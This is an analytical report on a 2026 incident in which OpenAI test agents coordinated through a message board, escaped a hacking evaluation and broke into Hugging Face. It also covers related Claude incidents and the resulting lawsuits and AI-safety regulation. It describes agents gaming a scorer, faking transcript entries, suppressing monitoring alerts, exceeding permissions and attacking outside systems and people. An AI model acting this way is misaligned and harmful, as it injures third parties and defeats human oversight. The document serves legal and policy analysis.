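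OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and emphasises that the agents had reduced safeguards. In later experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that its public products use. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

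OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it improved the monitors used in its review with the benefit of hindsight. An alert also helps only if staff respond well to it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the run continue. The new rule for the most severe alerts may be the more reassuring change. It requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

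Cotra has been more alarmed in her personal statements than in the joint report. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she says the incident might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get". She has also written that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She thinks that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside such a company. In her scenario, that operation would compromise the systems meant to detect it, recruit newer models, and gain influence as the company delegated more of its work.

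The incident supports the early part of this argument better than the later part. Agents did compromise OpenAI's systems, and they passed on what they had learned. On 19 July, instances of a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. But the agents in July were trying to get a passing score and made little effort to hide from people. "More than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and it is unclear how quickly agents would become as patient and secretive as the rest of the scenario requires. Cotra would presumably reply that going from hiding from a scorer to hiding from people is a small change.

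Others see the incident mainly as a failure of ordinary security. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident, and argues that talk of autonomous models helps the company avoid responsibility. Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), says that OpenAI knew agents were exploiting the package service but did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again, which he calls "nothing short of negligence".

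Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the difference was the models' capability. But even if the whole industry tests this way, the practice may have been adequate for earlier models and be inadequate now. OpenAI also had specific evidence by early July that these agents were breaking out of the test.

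The ordinary-failure reading best explains why the incident happened and lasted so long. Better isolation, or a decision to stop the run in June, would probably have prevented the attack. That does not make the incident minor, since companies' ordinary mistakes seldom lead to hundreds of agents attacking another firm.

This was a loss of control only under a broad definition. It fits the UN panel's definition, since OpenAI could not reliably constrain agents whose activity it had not noticed, but not the International AI Safety Report's, because OpenAI regained control once it looked. Neither report estimates the cost of the damage, but nothing in either suggests it came close to the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues' definition requires.

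### Incidents that needed no group

Other incidents in 2026 seem not to have depended on a group. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic discussed four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

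In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

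Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the incident took two months to be detected and reported, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had also taken unintended actions on other real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

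One false tip wastes little police time, but a tip line works only if most tips are sincere, and its staff cannot easily tell a confused AI agent from a nervous witness. If thousands of instances of one model made the same mistake in a week, staff could miss genuine tips among the false ones, even if the instances had no message board and did not coordinate.

These cases show that agents do not need encouragement from others to attack or deceive outsiders. As in the Hugging Face incident, agents in the cybersecurity tests reached real systems they were supposed to leave alone, and at least OpenAI and the UK institute had deliberately switched off safeguards.

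### What the numbers added

Having many agents helped most because each agent could use what the others discovered. Suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and any one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each. A lone agent then has a one in a billion chance of making all three. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is still only about 1 in 830,000. If they share what they find, only one agent needs to make each discovery. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 0.70, so the group's chance of making all three is about 0.70³, or 34%. For 120 agents that share, it would be about 0.14%, so having ten times as many agents raises the chance more than 200-fold.

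The real advantage was probably smaller, because instances of one model tend to miss the same things. In the actual attack, one agent found the exposed tokens and the first flaw in Hugging Face's software. But a different agent was the first to run commands there, after hundreds had joined in. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after news of the first flaw spread.

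Agents also left notes for their successors, and the group's work continued after its main coordinators had stopped. Stopping individual agents is therefore a weak remedy, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments, because what they have written remains. OpenAI had to shut down the whole test and clear the places where agents had stored messages and credentials.

A lone agent could not have done some of the research, because it could not have submitted its task to learn about the scorer and then used the answer. The board also gave hesitant agents a reason to continue, though nobody knows how many would have stopped without it. Leech and Fraser estimate that the attack might have cost between $150,000 and $1 million at consumer prices.

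The agents also got in each other's way, and their shared mistake about the scorer led hundreds of them to work on the wrong problem. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But they found it difficult to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. Measuring the group's contribution properly would require comparing the same agents on the same tasks with and without a shared board. The investigators note that reports on other companies' agents also describe improvised boards.

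## Who answers in law for what the agents did

OpenAI was easy to identify as the party to hold responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. It had built the models, launched the agents and kept the logs, and it publicly acknowledged that the agents were its own. In about four months, 15 states demanded explanations, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed the company, and California sued it. It was harder to find a legal rule that forbids what OpenAI had done. Many of the obvious rules depend on a person's intent, a customer's purchase or a victim's loss, and the attack fits them poorly.

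### From a letter to a lawsuit

The attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026. As their states' chief legal officers, they can usually enforce consumer-protection law without waiting for a victim to sue. According to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), they thought OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws on consumer protection and data privacy. They asked the company to preserve all relevant documents, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show it could run them responsibly. OpenAI did not have to obey the letter, but a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in any later case.

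Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena three weeks later. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, wanted to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley began his own inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

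The FTC, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

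California moved fastest from investigation to lawsuit. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

### California's case

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also alleges public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

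The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their safeguards for testing, and assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has not yet had a chance to contest these allegations at trial.

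The state's lawyers say OpenAI admitted to them that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that could matter more than the attack itself. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It is unclear how serious the undisclosed incidents were, or whether "lost control" was OpenAI's own description. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

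The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the profits from the practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation by each of the two defendants for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could also count misleading statements, which would make the total far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

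The nuisance claim is more unusual. Judges developed public nuisance for problems such as blocked roads and foul water, but California cities and counties have extended it to dangerous products. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for the cost of dealing with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was hazardous. The doctrine works best when the danger persists, and the attack on Hugging Face ended in July, so California has to show that OpenAI's testing is still dangerous. Boone noted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Bonta points to later evidence, including OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

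OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that California appeared to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The last claim contradicts the allegation of stonewalling, and a judge can test it fairly easily by comparing what the state asked for with what OpenAI handed over.

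### The private suits

Advocacy groups had gone to court before California did. At the end of September, a suit linked to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI called the suit meritless.

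Six weeks later, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. They want to halt further development of advanced models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and adds incidents involving an Australian government health database, a university's digital library and the state of Georgia's vote counts.

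Much of their evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. They cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In a lawsuit, such statements help show that a company knew of a danger. That could encourage companies to be less frank about risk, although a court would probably give more weight to internal records, such as the alert that OpenAI's staff handled on 27 June.

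Unlike California, the nonprofits would have to show that the practice cost them money or property, which the Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. California's Supreme Court eased this requirement in 2023 by accepting that an organisation can meet it by diverting staff time to fight the practice. The nonprofits would probably still have to link that staff time to each defendant. Private plaintiffs can obtain court orders and restitution under the law but not damages, so neither their suit nor California's would settle whether OpenAI owes Hugging Face compensation.

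### Computer crime without a guilty mind

Prosecutors would have had an easy case if people had done what the agents did. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and take information from it. Some of its offences cover damage that the intruder caused recklessly or even by accident, but the access must still be intentional.

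Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, whereas Navinder Sarao designed his trading program to do what it did. Under federal law, a company can commit a crime through its employees, but normally an employee must have the guilty state of mind. Courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew. That could help a prosecutor here, because one team at OpenAI knew about the message board while the leaders handling the July outage did not. But combining their knowledge does not create an intention that none of them had. Letting the test continue after 27 June looks reckless at most.

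A victim can also sue under the Act, but must prove the same unauthorised access. Congress expressly ruled out such suits for negligent software design, which is close to what OpenAI's critics accuse it of.

Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) that the FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. All the public legal actions are civil, though there could be an unannounced criminal investigation. Johnson found in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that experts and lawmakers who want AI companies to face consequences disagree over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the FTC's powers or new legislation, and that existing law may offer no clear answer.

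### Negligence

To prove negligence, a victim has to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI fell short of reasonable care, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm for which the law allows damages. The victim does not have to show intent.

Duty is probably the easiest element to establish, because California law generally requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to injure others. The evidence of breach is strong, because OpenAI's staff received warnings in May and June.

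OpenAI could reply that its competitors test models in the same way. Johnson notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) that evaluation groups such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on prompts to restrain them. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but courts need not accept it as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though most tugs had none.

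The dispute over foreseeability is about how precisely someone has to predict the harm. Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so it probably doesn't matter that nobody could have predicted the agents' exact route to Hugging Face. A break-in at another company is a fairly obvious danger when a developer tests hacking agents that have already reached the internet.

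Causation is less of a problem here than in most cases with many agents. Hugging Face would not need to prove which of 700 agents did what to recover from OpenAI, since all of them were OpenAI's. OpenAI could point to the access tokens that Hugging Face's users had exposed and to the flaws in the platform's software, but in California that kind of argument usually reduces the damages without defeating the claim.

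The loss itself may be harder to recover. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua. Hugging Face's costs for investigating and repairing its systems are concrete. A user who only spent a day replacing passwords would have a weaker claim, because courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In 2019, for instance, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near Los Angeles could not recover income lost because of a gas leak, since the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property.

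This case is also easier than some that may follow, because OpenAI did not take obvious precautions. It therefore does not test Hawthorne's worry about harm that reasonable care cannot prevent.

### A product that nobody sold

Product liability appears to solve the problem of harm caused by careful companies, because someone injured by a defective product can often recover damages without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts have begun to apply this to AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot made by Character Technologies to go ahead.

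But the rule generally applies only to products that a business sells or distributes. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards that was not on the market. A developer could therefore face stricter liability for a model it has tested and released than for a more dangerous one it is still testing. Product liability also mainly covers physical injury and damage to property, and a break-in that copies data may cause neither.

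Some activities carry strict liability even if nobody sells anything, such as blasting with explosives, which remains dangerous however careful the operator is. A court could treat tests of unrestrained hacking agents the same way, but this rule also focuses on physical harm. It might fit an attack that shut down a hospital better than one that copied code repositories.

### Employees who stray

An employer is usually liable for what employees do at work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. A delivery company, for example, is liable when a driver speeds to finish a round on time. Lawyers call a small departure from the route a detour, and the company normally remains liable. If the driver abandons the round to visit a friend in another city, lawyers call it a frolic, and the company is not liable.

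AI agents are not employees in law, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy. Most of the agents look like the speeding driver. Of those whose motives Wijk and colleagues labelled, nearly all were interested in the scorer because they were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set.

Agents that were helping others are a harder case. They were not doing their own assigned tasks, but they also had no private errands of the kind a driver has. If OpenAI's training in cooperation explains the help, the company could hardly call that help purely personal.

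### Yao's framework

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses these older doctrines to build a method for deciding who should pay when an agent causes harm. It sorts the relationship between a person and an AI system into three types:

- In tool use, the person controls each step. The ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply.
- In joint planning, the person and the system share the work. Usually the person sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it.
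- In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the person's goal with another.

Yao illustrates joint planning with a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the goal but not that way of reaching it. Yao illustrates drift with a companion chatbot that gradually moves a vulnerable user's conversation towards self-harm, although nothing the user asked for leads there.

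Under Yao's approach, a court would assess each harmful step separately rather than put the whole incident into one category. It would use the logs to determine whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals or actions connected that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, for instance by affecting outsiders, without anyone's confirmation.

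OpenAI had set a goal for every agent, so the second and third questions do most of the sorting here. Applied to the July incident, they give roughly these answers:

| What agents did | Connected to the assigned task? | Permitted? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the test program through its intended flaw | Yes | Yes | Joint planning, with no harmful step |
| Exchanged notes about their tasks through the package service | Yes | No | Joint planning by unauthorised means |
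| Broke into Hugging Face to find solutions or study the scorer | Yes | No | Joint planning by unauthorised means |
| Gave up their own runs for the group's research | Doubtful | No | Possibly drift |
| Explored stolen systems with no link to a task | No | No | Drift |

The break-in also crossed a high-risk boundary. The "GO" that one agent took as approval does not count, because Yao requires confirmation from a person.

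For joint planning, Yao borrows the test that separates employees from independent contractors. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for a contractor's methods. A person who gives an agent a broad goal is in a similar position, so Yao would usually hold liable the developer or deployer that left the agent's powers unrestricted. For drift, Yao treats the agent as being on a frolic, so the user is no longer responsible and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design.

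These distinctions matter a great deal to the man with the Davos sponsorship, because a different party built his agent. They matter less to OpenAI, which was developer, deployer and user at once, so it could escape liability as the user and still be liable as the developer. OpenAI had also told each agent which flaw to use, and that degree of control makes it look more like an employer than a client.

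The categories do change how much a victim has to prove. Under joint planning, the case would largely concern whether OpenAI had restrained its agents properly. Under drift, OpenAI would be liable even if it had been careful. A company that described its agents as having gone rogue would therefore be making the case for applying the stricter rule to itself. But Yao's strict rule is a form of product liability, which is a problem because OpenAI never sold the research model.

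Yao also proposes a standard of care under which an agent should describe any high-risk action and get a person's approval before taking it. The agent should also show how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and leave logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. OpenAI's test fell short on the first requirement and probably on the last, given the false entries in some transcripts. If logs are missing or self-serving, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging. That rule would help a state that says it has received little more than redacted messages and blog posts.

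The framework assumes one person working with one agent, but on the message board agents took assignments from each other. To establish how an agent's goal led to a stolen credential, a court might have to trace the steps through several other agents' transcripts. The investigators could match messages to their senders only because one company held nearly all the records. This would be much harder if the agents had different owners.

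### Why the states chose consumer law

Consumer-protection law avoids several of these problems. Under the federal statute the FTC enforces, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither test requires intent. California's law also lets the state act against statements likely to deceive the public, without proving that anyone intended to.

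This shifts the case from the agents' conduct to what people at OpenAI did beforehand. California has to show what OpenAI promised about its testing, what its staff knew, and how far the two differed, but it does not have to explain why an agent posted "GO".

In 2015 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that later revived the casino-hotel case, allowed the FTC to treat poor security as unfair when it pursued the hotel group Wyndham, whose guests' payment details had been stolen by hackers. But those guests were Wyndham's own customers, whereas the people most exposed in July were users of Hugging Face, many of whom may have had no dealings with OpenAI. The deception claim has a similar weakness, because the people who heard OpenAI's assurances were not necessarily the ones its agents harmed.

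Deception law also gives companies an incentive to say little about safety, because a company that makes no safety promises cannot break them. California has partly addressed this by requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but companies outside such rules would still have that incentive.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Critics such as Khlaaf, and Tucker and colleagues, see talk of "rogue" AI as a corporate excuse. California has adopted the same position, and its lawyers dismiss "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and refer to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also reportedly refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

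Yet officials who talk about rogue AI have not excused OpenAI. Marshall used the phrase when he announced Alabama's subpoena, but he also compared the incident to a lab leak, and people who worry about lab leaks usually want to hold the lab responsible. Bird said the AI had "weaponized itself" but blamed OpenAI for managing the test badly.

California has largely ruled out autonomy as a defence. Under a state law, AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability just because the system acted autonomously. Yao describes the law as rejecting autonomy as a complete excuse. OpenAI could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others were partly at fault.

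Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, takes a position between these camps. He argues that existing law can deal with many mistakes by AI agents but is strained when delegation turns into loss of control. The two Californian lawsuits differ in almost exactly this way. Bonta assumes that OpenAI could test its models safely if it took more care, so a judge could order better isolation and monitoring, and could make OpenAI's new rule on pausing tests after severe alerts binding. The nonprofits argue that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists. If they are right, an order to take more care would achieve little, and only an order to stop building the models would be effective.

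The proceedings so far support the view that the company has to answer for its agents. Every public action is against companies, and OpenAI's published replies do not claim that the agents' autonomy excuses the company. The proceedings give much less support to the view that existing law is adequate, because no court has ruled on liability and the states have chosen claims that involve neither intent nor compensation. California's account of the July attack is more convincing than the nonprofits', since stopping the test in June would probably have prevented the attack. It is hard to judge whether the same is true of the other incidents OpenAI admitted to, because so many of them remain undisclosed.

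## California and European rules on loss of control

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California and the European Union already had rules for AI developers that named loss of control as a danger. Both sets of rules rely mainly on developers assessing their own risks and reporting incidents, so their failure to prevent the attack is not very surprising. But California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. The EU sets a five-day deadline for reporting breaches of this kind, though lawyers dispute whether EU law covers a model that its developer is still testing.

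### What California's law requires

State senator Scott Wiener wrote California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

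The law's central term is catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
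- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or removes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
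2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's law does not define loss of control. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

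A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for them.

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must publish a safety framework that addresses the risk that such a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027.

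### The Hugging Face attack, clause by clause

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The first three clauses support that conclusion.

The first clause requires an injury as well as a security failure. If the agents that took over an OpenAI research cluster had copied a model's weights, the first clause would have required OpenAI to report it only if someone had been hurt.

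The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which meets two of the second clause's three descriptions of dangerous conduct. But the clause also requires a minimum level of harm, and nobody has suggested that the attack injured 50 people or did $1 billion of damage.

The third clause does not apply because nobody was hurt. This threshold is strange because a single broken arm would meet it, but damage to data, a market or a court's records would not, however severe.

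The fourth clause is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury or property damage, and OpenAI's agents did try to deceive automated checks. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym tests hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

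California could therefore argue that the faked entries in at least 96 transcripts were reportable, because the clause does not clearly require the deception to succeed. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which measures performance and does not restrain anyone. It could also say that cheating on a test does not show a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The second answer is stronger, so the state's conclusion is defensible, but less obvious than most of the coverage implied. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Their conduct may fit the clause better, because their ordinary work was not an evaluation.

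A wider definition alone might not have helped in time. OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the agents on 27 June. If that had triggered a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in began. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 2 July, nine days before the break-in. Even with that earlier report, SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test.

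### A law that relies on companies' own promises

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. By September he was more critical. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted the original version, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours. A model acting autonomously without a user's request could have counted as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The July attack would have fitted that wording better, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

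Newsom argued in the veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes him as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". ARI objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

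A complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, shows what such outside checking can achieve. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework but makes that framework binding. In its framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the four dangers.

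OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that policy includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI's position is difficult to defend under SB 53. If it did assess the models for loss of control under its published framework, it should have summarised the catastrophic risks and the results when it released the models. If it did not, it seems to have broken its own framework. It could be fined at most $3 million for three violations.

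The Midas Project's complaint does not depend on anyone having been hurt, so the framework is the more useful part of SB 53 for catching problems early. But, like deception law, the framework gives companies a reason to promise little.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judges the law more favourably. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench bad policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. By that standard, the reporting clauses did badly in July, because the most informative incident so far did not trigger them. Ziosi and colleagues also say that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that it needs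 a stronger system for evaluating models.

### Proposals to change it

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to it. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development.

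Its definition of a serious incident is narrow. The conduct must be capable of bypassing a third party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information, though no one has to be hurt. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition, but the agents' earlier attacks on OpenAI's own systems would not, nor would the false tip that a Claude model sent to the police in Philadelphia.

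OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules. It says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it can afford them. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who points out that OpenAI's competitors may not be able to. That is a reason to adjust the duties to a company's size, but not a reason to drop monitoring, because a smaller developer's agents are just as able to break into a hospital.

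California legislators introduced several bills on 7 December 2026. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, builds on SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that, once the bill's technical problems are fixed, it would bring the law closer to what it should have been from the start. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors would directly address ARI's complaint. They might also have noticed in June that agents were using a package service as a message board.

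SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is much more aggressive. It would limit how much computing power developers can use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, presented the new proposals with the bill's author, Josh Becker.

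Congress could override much of this. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It takes effect in 2027, so it did not apply to the July attack. The proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad enough to include a system that merely departs from its operators' rules. It would therefore cover the coding agent that wiped a production database,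 as the UN panel's definition arguably does.

### What Europe's Code covers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how a company can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to satisfy the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

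Every signatory to that chapter must assess four risks, including loss of control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines this as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Like the UN panel's definition, this one applies regardless of how hard it would be to regain control.

Signatories must also consider a list of possible sources of risk, which includes ten tendencies a model might have. Two of these, "colluding" with other AI models or systems and mis-coordination or conflict with them, cover all three failures in Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy. A separate list includes interactions with other AI systems.

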